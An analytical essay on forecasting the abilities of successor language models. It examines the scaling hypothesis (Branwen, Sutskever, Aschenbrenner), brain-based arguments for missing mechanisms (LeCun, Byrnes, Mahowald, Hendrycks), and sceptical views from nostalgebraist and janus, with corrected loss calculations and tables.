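### Why Branwen doubted it, and what changed his mind

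Branwen had never found this argument convincing. He thought it resembled a magic trick in which information theory goes in and intelligence comes out. Computer scientists already knew of procedures that could solve any problem in principle but would need a computer bigger than the universe, and prediction might be another. The signal from reasoning might be so faint that a network would need more text than exists to learn it. The network's design might be unable to represent abstract ideas, so its loss would stop falling while still too high. Or the network might keep learning facts and phrases forever without learning to reason.

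GPT-3 persuaded him because it could learn a task from examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100, although OpenAI had given it no component for learning new tasks. Its parameters do not change while it reads the examples, so anything it learns about the task comes through ordinary prediction.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, and found that larger models often gained more from examples in the prompt. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, examples in a fill-in-the-blank format made the smallest model almost 20 per cent worse but raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76 to 86 per cent. Shortly before, other researchers had found that doubling model size brought a gain of only 1.5 per cent on this test, and had concluded that expanding hardware and data by more orders of magnitude was not the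 way forward.

Branwen suggested how scale could do this. He called networks lazy, meaning that they learn superficial solutions first. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so when there is little data, memorising is enough. The internet contains far too many sums to memorise. At some point the general procedure becomes the more efficient way to predict them, and the network may switch to it quite abruptly. Similarly, when the text contains enough slightly different tasks, the network is pushed towards a general procedure for learning tasks. Branwen supposed that GPT-2 was too small for this or had not been trained for long enough.

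If this is right, it explains why an ability can appear suddenly and why it is hard to forecast. When the switch happens depends on how many examples of a skill the data contains and how varied they are, and nobody had measured either. Branwen's account was a conjecture drawn from several lines of research, and he said the underlying questions were still heavily disputed.

He also called GPT-3's learning from examples "unpredicted", which slightly overstates the case. GPT-2 had shown a weak form of this ability, and Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as a test of the hypothesis that the ability would strengthen with scale. They foresaw the general ability but didn't say which tasks it would cover. The blogger nostalgebraist found the same results disappointing.

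### The loss of a hypothetical GPT-4

Branwen tried to work out how far a successor might go. He used the curve that Brown and colleagues had fitted to their models:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which gives a loss of 1.73. A model with 1,000 times as much compute would have a loss of 1.24. For GPT-2, he read a perplexity of about 10 off a chart and converted it into a loss of 3.3. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. GPT-3 had therefore roughly halved the loss. He asked what a further fall of about 30 per cent would bring, if that halving had brought so much new ability.

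The figure for GPT-2 is in the wrong units. Branwen took the logarithm of 10 to base 2, which gives bits, but the curve is in nats, the unit Kaplan and colleagues use for loss. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30.

| Model | Branwen's figure | Loss in nats per token | Fall from the model before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 | 2.30 | |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 25% (Branwen: about 50%) |
| Hypothetical GPT-4 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 28% (Branwen: about 30%) |

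Two calculations support the correction. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for parameters also gives 2.30 nats for a model of GPT-2's size. On the curve that Branwen used, halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much compute, but GPT-3 used perhaps 80 to 300 times as much as GPT-2.

He does not specify how much ability a given fall in loss will produce, so the correction helps his case less than it first appears to. He had presented the next step as smaller than the last one. In consistent units, it is slightly larger in proportion (28 per cent against about 25) and nearly as large in absolute terms (0.49 nats against 0.57). If the earlier fall was enough to produce GPT-3's new abilities, the next one should produce a comparable gain. But he had overstated the earlier fall by a factor of two, and that made no difference to his conclusion.

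The human level of loss is just as uncertain. At 4.3 characters per token, the average in Kaplan and colleagues' training text, 0.7 bits per character equals 2.1 nats per token. GPT-2's loss was slightly above that and GPT-3's was well below it. But in a footnote, Branwen guesses that GPT-3 makes about twice the error of a person, which would put the human level at 0.86 nats. On the curve, reaching 0.86 takes 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the compute in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would reach that level in 2027, though Branwen calls the extrapolation irresponsible and notes that most people expected the trend to break.

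So one of his figures puts people between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the other puts them six orders of magnitude beyond GPT-3. This conflict left a forecaster with no usable value for a "low enough" loss. It doesn't refute the argument, because he had found no measurement of people on the kind of text that GPT-3 learned from, and the 0.7 comes from different text.

The 1.24 figure is itself doubtful, because Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to fail by the time the loss fell to about 1.7 nats, almost exactly GPT-3's loss. They conjectured that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in natural language, in which case no amount of compute would reduce the loss to 1.24. Branwen made his figure conditional on the curve continuing for another three orders of magnitude.

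### From a lower loss to a particular ability

If the successor did reach 1.24, the fall of 0.49 nats per token would be about 0.16 bits per character, more than 1,600 times the loss added by losing track of who is alive. A model could achieve that fall entirely by learning more names, quotations and turns of phrase, and still describe someone as alive ten sentences after they died. The claim that low loss requires reasoning is sound at the limit, where a network makes no avoidable errors, but short of that limit the average loss does not show which errors a model has stopped making.

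There is still reason to expect the next model to be better at many things. Training penalizes every kind of error at once, and Brown and colleagues found that lower loss came with consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks. Branwen had noticed in his own experiments that the last small reductions in loss substantially improved the quality of the text. He also pointed to image classifiers that kept getting better at adapting to new tasks as they grew, even after their scores on the original task had levelled off.

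The view that scale alone brings new abilities doesn't predict which ones, and the standard tests were little help. Branwen thought that nothing in GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA or similar benchmarks would have led anyone to expect its jokes and stories. He did make one fairly concrete guess by eyeballing the graphs, which was that models would master WinoGrande by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. But when he asked what a scaled-up model would learn, he answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did. By December 2020 almost no researcher had publicly stated which abilities a model of one, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would have.

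### What the view takes from biology

Branwen wrote that powerful networks are just weak ones scaled up, much as human brains look like "scaled-up primate brains". Neuroscientists dispute this account of the brain, but if it is true, language and mathematics came from more of the same tissue. He also compared a scalable network design to the brain because both can use much the same machinery for very different problems.

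Neither comparison uses a synapse count. A forecaster who relies on brain size expects human-like ability at around 10¹⁴ parameters, or at whatever size the chosen brain region implies. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, there is no such threshold, and new abilities keep appearing as models grow and need not stop at the human level. Branwen's argument refers to people only as predictors of text whose loss a network might match. He admired Moravec's timetable and thought that events were bearing it out, but his argument from prediction does not depend on it.

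The primate analogy supports the idea that greater size can produce new kinds of ability, but it is no guide to how much larger a language model must be. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, while GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

According to Branwen, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind drew a different lesson from the brain and held a weak scaling hypothesis. In this view, compute matters, but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, much as if they were rebuilding a mammal's brain one module at a time. Both camps expected each piece to improve with size, but they disagreed about whether anyone had to design the pieces.

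### Sutskever's version

In the Stanford eCorner talk *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, assumed that biological neurons may not be very different from artificial ones. If so, a large network that predicts the next word very well may be doing something not very different from what people do when they speak.

He also made the argument from prediction briefly in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. He said that a network learns "a world model" when it learns to predict the next word accurately in many different texts. The transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), lists this among the highlights. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after GPT-4's launch.

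Branwen's argument goes only as far as human-level prediction, but Sutskever's goes further. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that a network trained to imitate people could at best equal them. Sutskever disagreed, arguing that to predict people well, a network has to understand the reality that led them to write what they wrote. Someone could then ask it what a person of exceptional insight would do, and it might work out the answer even if no such person had ever lived. This is possible, but a network can reach low loss without this ability, because training rewards it for predicting what people wrote and not for finding better answers that none of them thought of.

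Even in that interview, Sutskever expected next-token prediction to go very far but not to be quite the final form of human-level AI. His later statements stressed its limits more. At a conference in 2024 he said "Pre-training as we know it will end", as recorded on the blog New Savanna. He told Patel (2025), in *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Branwen had expected generalisation to improve with size, so this is a serious concession from one of the view's best-known advocates.

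### Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this view to forecast the abilities of models by the end of 2027. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he counted the orders of magnitude by which effective compute grew from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and estimated how many more would follow by that date. He assumed that a similar increase would bring a similar gain in ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so an algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute adds one order of magnitude.

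| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 orders | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 orders | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 orders | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Other changes | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |
| Human comparison | from preschooler to smart high-schooler | to an expert with a PhD |

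He concluded that models able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 were "strikingly plausible". His best guess of five orders of magnitude is higher than his own inputs suggest. Compute and algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude a year, which together gives four orders in four years. Reaching five requires the larger increase in compute that he called only plausible. With four orders, the second jump is smaller than the first.

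Aschenbrenner calls the "other changes" unhobbling, by which he means ways of getting more out of an existing model. Letting a model write out its reasoning, for example, could help more on mathematical problems than a tenfold increase in compute. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, the GPT-4 base model scored 5 per cent, the released version scored 20 per cent, and later training, tools and supporting software took the same base model to nearly 40 per cent. He expected a similar gain from letting models think for longer. In the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play had replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved the same way, four orders of magnitude more computation while thinking would be equivalent to about three more of training, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

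Including these gains makes his forecast more realistic than one based on size, but it also moves the forecast away from the claim that scale alone is enough. The score rose from 5 to 40 per cent with the same GPT-4 base model, so a forecaster who knew that model's exact loss could not have predicted from it which score to expect.

Aschenbrenner thought there was a real chance that loss would stop falling as new text ran out. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and the main public crawl of the web held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating text helps for a while, but after about 16 passes it adds almost nothing. He guessed that the laboratories would avoid a stall by having models generate their own data or practise on problems, as a student works through a textbook.

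The school ages are the weakest part of the method. They are based on what impressed people about each model. GPT-2, for example, could sometimes produce a coherent paragraph, which would be impressive in a preschooler. Aschenbrenner called the comparison highly imperfect but still used it to set the size of the next jump. By his reckoning, the models' equivalent age rose about three years for every calendar year, so four more years would take it from 17 to nearly 30. Lawfare called the claim that GPT-4 is as smart as a bright high-schooler a leap of faith. GPT-4 did beat most high-schoolers in exams, but a high-schooler who does well in exams can also remember last week and spend a month on a project. A research job depends heavily on long-term memory and long independent work, and Aschenbrenner lists both among the things that models still lacked.

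Aschenbrenner argued that scores on tasks follow steady trends as compute grows, just as loss does, and that it is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". OpenAI had shown such a trend for GPT-4 on programming problems, across six orders of magnitude of compute. His favourite example of a failed sceptical forecast supports his argument less well. When the MATH benchmark of competition problems came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent, and its creators wrote that relying on greater size alone would be impractical if existing trends continued. About a year later the best score was 50 per cent. Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, reached that level by attempting each problem 64 times and taking the most common answer, so the score reflects more than scale. The benchmark's creators had also relied on a trend, so anyone who follows Aschenbrenner's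 advice to trust trend lines has to choose the right graph before the next model's scores are known.

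## The view that new abilities need mechanisms the brain has and language models lack

Aschenbrenner counted long-term memory among the things that models still lacked, and he expected developers to supply it by 2027. Others take gaps of this kind as a sign that scaling up language models is the wrong way to get certain abilities. Their reasoning usually has this form:

1. People have some ability, such as learning a trade on the job.
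2. The brain provides it through a particular mechanism, such as lasting changes to its synapses.
3. Language models lack that mechanism.
4. Larger language models will therefore not gain the ability, but models with the mechanism will.

Forecasters who hold this view predict that the next model will lack a specific ability, however large the model is. They don't need a synapse count or a loss curve to make this forecast. Because it is specific, it is easier to prove wrong than a general forecast of improvement. Neuroscience can support the claim about how the brain produces the ability, but the forecast also assumes that there is no other way to produce it.

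### Building the brain's parts one at a time

Branwen's "weak scaling hypothesis" is a mild version of this view. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he used it to explain why DeepMind, which had far more staff and steadier funding than OpenAI, had not built GPT-3. By his account, DeepMind was looking for a separate algorithm for each problem that every animal's brain solves, such as exploring, remembering and working out which action earned a reward. A rat faces the same basic problems as a person, so most of the work would be in building a system as capable as a rat. Branwen thought that DeepMind had spent a decade on the brain's pieces and would need one or two more decades.

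DeepMind's own publications resemble this outsider's description. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and a neuroscientist by training, wrote *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) with three colleagues. They argued that the brain can suggest new algorithms and show that an existing one is worth pursuing. One of their examples was DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which stored moments of play and trained on them again later, much as the hippocampus seems to replay recent events during rest. Another was a method that protects the connections most important for old tasks while a network learns new ones. But they treated biological plausibility as a guide, and accepted that all that matters to an engineer is what works.

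Hassabis has since named continual learning, long-term planning and better memory among the things current models lack. He has said that human-level AI may take one or two more breakthroughs as well as further scaling. This is a weaker claim than the argument above, because he doesn't claim that scaling alone must fail.

DeepMind's researchers also found that one item on such a list, learning how to learn, can emerge from training without being designed, provided the designers supply a memory. Branwen includes this ability among the problems that every brain must solve. Matthew Botvinick, one of Hassabis's co-authors in 2017, worked on networks that acquired it whichever architecture the team used. Branwen quotes him as saying that it is bound to happen in any system that has a memory, if reinforcement learning shapes that memory over a series of related tasks.

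### Language without thought

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, base their argument on how the human brain divides its work. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, getting words and grammar right, from functional linguistic competence, using language to get things done in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, knowledge and an understanding of other people.

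In people, different parts of the brain support language and thought. Brain scans show a network of areas, usually on the left side, that responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and handle complicated social situations. People with semantic dementia, by contrast, can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange.

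| Ability | Brain system in people | Language models up to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and word use | language network | near human level in English |
| Logic, arithmetic, reading code | multiple demand network | good with small numbers, poor with large ones |
| Following a story over time | default network | could refer to a dog just after stating that there was none |
| Working out what others believe | theory of mind network | strong scores fell below chance after simple changes to the test |

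Mahowald and colleagues found that formal competence improves greatly with more training text, while functional competence improves less consistently. Developers had therefore started to train models on human feedback and connect them to calculators and other programs. Mahowald and colleagues expected further progress to come from combining a language model with systems for knowledge and reasoning. Designers could build these systems as separate parts, or training could lead a single network to develop specialised parts. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models? (2025)* adds that if models do not keep the two kinds of competence apart internally, they may need new architectures or training methods that push them to do so.

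The brain evidence shows that people can have language without reasoning, but it doesn't show that a network trained on language will lack reasoning. A person's language network does no arithmetic, but GPT-4 could add small numbers, so its training had already produced more than the counterpart of a language network. Mahowald and colleagues write that text holds so much information about the world that a model trained only on text could in principle acquire much of functional competence, and that a system without the brain's divisions could behave the same way. They recommend separate mechanisms only as the safest route, so their argument gives a forecaster little reason to rule out an ability in the next model.

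### Planning with a model of the world

Sutskever says a network acquires a world model by predicting text, but Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks next-token prediction is the wrong way to get one. He uses "world model" to mean a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes how an agent would use it. The agent first estimates the current state of its surroundings and proposes a series of actions. The world model predicts the result, another component scores how bad that result would be, and the agent revises its plan until the score is low enough. LeCun compares some of the agent's parts to brain regions, such as its short-term memory to the hippocampus and the built-in part of its scoring component to the amygdala.

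LeCun hopes to build systems that can plan in unfamiliar situations and learn physical skills quickly. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and he attributes this to what the teenager already knows about how objects move.

LeCun accepts learning by prediction but objects to what current networks predict. He has compared machine learning to a cake in which unsupervised learning, mostly the prediction of unlabelled data, is the bulk and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Branwen took GPT-3 as a sign that unsupervised learning was making progress. Much of the detail in a video or a sentence is unpredictable, so LeCun wants networks to predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore the rest.

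In talks from 2023 onwards he added an argument about errors. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course and that the model can never recover. The probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is then

P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1 per cent chance of error, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being correct. A larger model may make fewer errors per token, but a harder task usually takes more tokens. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake is doubtful. The formula does not apply to a model that detects and corrects its mistakes, just as it does not apply to a person who writes one word at a time and then revises.

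### Learning after training

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually train a model, freeze its parameters, evaluate it and deploy it, after which it learns nothing from its conversations. Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after training ends, is therefore the most common candidate for the missing ability.

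The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks language models lack the right learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units that together run one fairly uniform learning algorithm, starting from random connections. Elsewhere he writes that innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem act as the algorithm's reward system. People went from the savannah to farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. He expects that an AI with the right algorithm could found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, but that language models never will, whatever further training or supporting software developers add.

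Byrnes and Dewey draw opposite lessons from the small size of the genome. Dewey took it as a hint that a simple design might work if it were large enough. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He expects it to need very little compute, and guesses that one consumer gaming chip would be enough to train it to human level, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. He points out that older networks and transformers (the design behind GPT-3) follow different scaling curves, so a curve fitted to one algorithm does not apply to the next. This is a fair warning against extrapolation, but it gives no reason to expect the next curve to be better.

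The cortex proves that some algorithm can do what people do. Readers commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* discussed whether that algorithm is very different from a transformer. One, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, thought that the cortex and transformers do roughly the same kind of thing. If so, the missing parts are in deeper regions of the brain, and developers could add their equivalents to a language model. Another noted that several rival network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the rival designs may all share the same flaw.

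Neuroscientists cannot yet decide between them. Byrnes himself writes that dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another. His claim that a brain-like algorithm would provide the missing abilities therefore cannot be tested until someone can say what the algorithm is.

Sutskever described a similar gap in a 2025 interview with Patel. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He said that models score very well on tests, but that a coding model can fix one bug by introducing another, then fix the second by bringing back the first. He compared such models to a student who has practised contest programming for 10,000 hours and may still do worse in a career than one who practised for 100.

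Sutskever discussed the value function as a possible missing mechanism. It is a running estimate of how well things are going before a task is finished. Emotions may play this role in people. He mentioned a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and still did well on tests, but took hours to decide which socks to wear. Sutskever also thought that anything a system can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. On his account, then, a value function affects how much training an ability takes more than whether the ability is possible.

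Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* places Sutskever on Patel's side of the argument about continual learning and Anthropic on the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel thinks the lack of these abilities already shows in the economy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he borrows Byrnes's comparison with a skilled immigrant, who fits into a new economy at once, to argue that firms would not need years to adopt a machine that learned as people do. The comparison is useful but a little unfair, since employers already have contracts, training and managers designed for people.

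### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to locate the gaps. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of human test results, and makes each worth 10 points.

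| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | inferring an unstated rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | remembering sounds |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | avoiding invented facts |
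| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | visual reasoning, scanning an image |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | seven of ten tests, including reaction time |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

The memory tests are tasks that most people find easy, such as summarising the end of a story they read yesterday or using a format agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long-term storage as perhaps the most important bottleneck. They warn that a model with a total score of 90 but zero for storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They scored only these two models, so the table doesn't show how the models of 2026 would perform.

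At least 12 of the 30 points gained between the two models came from tests with images or sound, which the graders counted GPT-4 as unable to handle. Another 7 came from reasoning, which in people depends on a system separate from language. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to work through problems at length before answering and, as far as is publicly known, did not give it a separate reasoning module like the brain's. This counts against the conclusion, drawn from the brain's layout, that reasoning needs such a module, although the gain in reasoning also took more than making GPT-4 larger.

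A score of zero shows that a model lacks an ability, but not which mechanism would supply it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that a developer cannot pass by excelling in only a few favourable areas. But the definition does not specify whether performance after prompting is enough. This matters a great deal for memory, because a model can answer questions about yesterday if its prompt includes yesterday's notes.

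### Other ways to the same ability

The way people do something is weak evidence that a machine must do it the same way. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A calculator does arithmetic without anything like a human brain, and a language model that can use one doesn't need to do sums the way the brain does. But a substitute may provide the ability its engineers wanted and lack others that the natural mechanism also provides. For example, a bird can use its wings to land on a branch, which an aeroplane can't do.

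Hendrycks and colleagues reply similarly about memory. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a very long prompt in place of lasting memory, or a search tool in place of reliable recall. They argue that such substitutes are expensive to run and fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it gains experience. Their objection to long prompts is partly about cost, so it will weaken if long prompts become cheaper and models get better at using them.

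Training can also produce a mechanism that nobody designed. The best-known case is GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, and researchers have more recently reported a structure in a trained model that resembles a shared workspace in the brain. Byrnes replies that continual learning cannot arise this way. In the discussion under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a person's learning changes the brain's connections over a very large number of steps, and that a network with frozen weights would have to imitate all of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing and generating text.

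Many developers hope to avoid the problem by keeping memory outside the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that the field largely treats continual learning as managing the model's context, the text it can see while it works. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that written notes and memory files will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, because newer models handle them better. But it also reports that models vary in this skill. Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, which Claude ignored.

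### The linear-algebra test

Byrnes proposes an experiment to test whether taking notes can substitute for learning. Developers would train a language model on text with linear algebra and everything derived from it removed. They would then put linear-algebra textbooks in the model's context, let it write unlimited notes, and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. A person new to the subject could succeed after weeks or months of study.

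His reason is that a transformer processes text through its layers in order, so what a late layer works out about one token cannot reach an early layer at a later token. Understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A model with frozen weights has to work through all these steps within a limited number of layers, and start again for every new token. He thinks notes do not help, because they are only more text for the model to process in the same way.

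A critic in the same discussion answers that notes do carry results back to the model's early layers, which can read a good explanation once the model has written it down and build on it. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit the way it reads, and the activations it stores for earlier text would then do much the same job as updated weights. The critic grants that current models are bad at this and that it might be very inefficient.

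Byrnes accepts that in a trivial sense a model with a long enough context can compute anything. The disagreement is therefore about how compactly a new concept can be explained to a frozen network. An experiment could measure this, but nobody has run one. Removing every trace of linear algebra from the training text would be hard because so much of science and programming uses it, and a model trained on the remaining text might fail for lack of other knowledge. Byrnes points to indirect signs, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data. That spending fits his theory, but companies would also pay for data if it were just the cheapest way to teach a model.

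Even a clear failure would limit successor models less than it seems. The critic suggests that automating AI research may require few new concepts, since models have already learned the field's existing ones in training. Byrnes says that if a program collected new data and retrained the model in a loop, any continual learning would come from that program and not from imitation. His thesis could then be true of the language model even if the product built around it kept learning, so a forecast of the next system's abilities has to cover the product.

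### What would count against each claim

| Holder | Mechanism | Ability it should bring | Observation that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind in 2020, as Branwen describes it | separately designed algorithms for each of the brain's tasks | animal-level and then human-level general intelligence | one simple design acquires most of these abilities through scale |
| Mahowald and colleagues | separate systems for language and for thought, whether built or learned | consistent reasoning, story tracking and social understanding | a model does all of this reliably on altered tests, using the same internal circuits for language and thought |
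| LeCun | a world model that predicts the effects of actions, used to compare plans | planning in unfamiliar situations, quick learning of physical skills | a model trained only to predict tokens does both reliably |
| Hassabis | lasting memory, planning and continual learning | coherent work over long periods | a larger model completes months-long projects without new methods for any of the three |
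| Byrnes | a learning algorithm like the cortex's, with innate rewards | mastering new concepts, running a company unaided | a language model with frozen weights passes the linear-algebra test or builds such a company |
| Sutskever | perhaps a value function that works as emotions do | sound judgement in new cases, learning from little practice | larger models trained in the same way learn new skills from as little practice as people |
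| Hendrycks and colleagues | a memory that absorbs experience, for instance by adjusting weights | learning that lasts for days and weeks | a model with only long prompts and notes does equally well at a reasonable cost |

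## The case against forecasting new abilities from brains or trends

Every forecast so far starts from something people can measure or describe, such as a synapse count, a loss curve or a mechanism in the cortex. In 2021 two writers argued that such evidence does not support the forecasts. The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that larger language models would gain any new kind of ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, was sure that machines would one day match people, but denied that anyone could work out the date from biology.

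### The step that nostalgebraist rejects

nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, breaks the argument from prediction, as Branwen and others had made it, into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, without any new ideas.
2. It could fall all the way to the floor, where only the true unpredictability of text remains.
3. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities.
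4. Abilities grow quickly enough as loss falls for an affordable increase in scale to make models noticeably smarter.

He accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. The second and third describe the endpoint but not how much compute it takes to get there. Human-level ability might take one more order of magnitude of compute, or a hundred. The abilities people care about most might even emerge only with the last small reduction in loss before it reaches its minimum, a difference too small for any practical test set to detect.

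Branwen had worried about the same thing until GPT-3 changed his mind. So nostalgebraist thought the case for the fourth step rested entirely on the observation that GPT-3 is meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and he considered the evidence for this poor.

He still expected bigger models to have a large but banal effect, automating all the routine language work that one could almost imagine giving to GPT-3. They would more often produce text that sounds like reasoning, but would remain weak at reasoning relative to their other abilities. They would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. He thought most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models, and that scale mainly "de-noised" what those could already do. He published the essay unfinished, four months after writing it, with a warning that he no longer endorsed all of it.

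### What a prompt measures

Training rewards a language model for continuing text plausibly, and people often write things that are wrong, so a model may give a wrong answer even when it could give the right one. Its score on a prompt depends on both whether it can identify the intended task and whether it can do that task. If larger models get better at identifying the task, their scores rise even when their ability to do it has not changed. So prompting can understate what a model can do and still overstate how much it gained from scale.

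Experiments by janus, another writer who works closely with language models, suggest that this happened with translation. When GPT-3 failed to translate a French sentence without examples, it often gave a blank line or repeated the French rather than giving a wrong translation. Adding examples helped mostly by making clear that the user wanted a translation, since nobody can learn French from a hundred sentence pairs. This weakens the result that had persuaded Branwen, that larger models gain more from examples in the prompt.

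nostalgebraist also compares GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller. On most of the tasks that Brown and colleagues tested, GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a BERT-Large that researchers had trained further on the task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or its extra size had added surprisingly little. He first wrote that nobody knew which. In a later note he corrected himself, because researchers had found a way to tune the prompt by training, and this made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3, so the question stayed open where it mattered most. The comparison also leaves out a practical difference: a single GPT-3 did all these tasks, while BERT needed separate training for each.

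### Why he expected no sudden jumps

The training objective gave him a reason to expect slow, even progress. The error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Raising p from 10 to 20 per cent removes 0.69 nats of error, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent removes only 0.12. A growing model therefore gains most from improving where it is worst, so it should become passable at all skills before it excels at any of them. A much smaller model should already show a rough version of any skill that GPT-3 has.

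One of his examples concerns American presidents. Researchers at OpenAI had reported that models with 100 million parameters answer "George Washington" for every president, whereas models with 3 billion get the order right. He gave the models a list of presidents with their dates in office and measured the probability they assigned to each next name. The small GPT-2 models gave the right name a low probability, but it was often among their ten most likely answers. The ability grew gradually with model size, and the apparent stages came from looking only at the top answer.

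He had also run a blog-writing program on four models in turn, from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters, and had read tens of thousands of samples. The last model felt a little smarter than the first, but he could not name one thing that the program had learned at any step. Larger models wrote for longer before producing something absurd, but what they produced was just as absurd. In one GPT-3 sample, Dumbledore dies and then turns up alive in a hospital wing, and the story breaks off into a cheerful film review. Branwen had used the same kind of mistake as an example of what must disappear as a model's loss falls. nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 would still make it, but less often.

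The argument from the training objective is incomplete because the formula shows how much an improvement would lower the model's loss, but not how much capacity it would require. If a skill depends on a general procedure that takes a lot of capacity, a network may not learn that procedure until it is large enough, and may then learn it quickly, as Branwen supposed for addition. Arithmetic was the one exception that nostalgebraist knew of. He later added another, from early results of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Of four tasks shown, two improved smoothly and two jumped at around 100 billion parameters. These selected examples show that jumps happen, but not how common they are.

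### How steady improvement can produce a sudden ability

In a comment under the essay, janus agreed with much of it but defended the fourth step. Many tasks need a long series of correct choices, so a small gain on each choice can decide whether the task is possible at all. Suppose that a task takes 100 tokens and that one bad token ruins it:

| Acceptable tokens | Chance of completing the task |
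|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

LeCun used this formula to argue that long answers are bound to go wrong. janus instead concluded from it that a model can suddenly do things that were hopeless before just by becoming more reliable. If so, a new ability may mostly require "de-noising".

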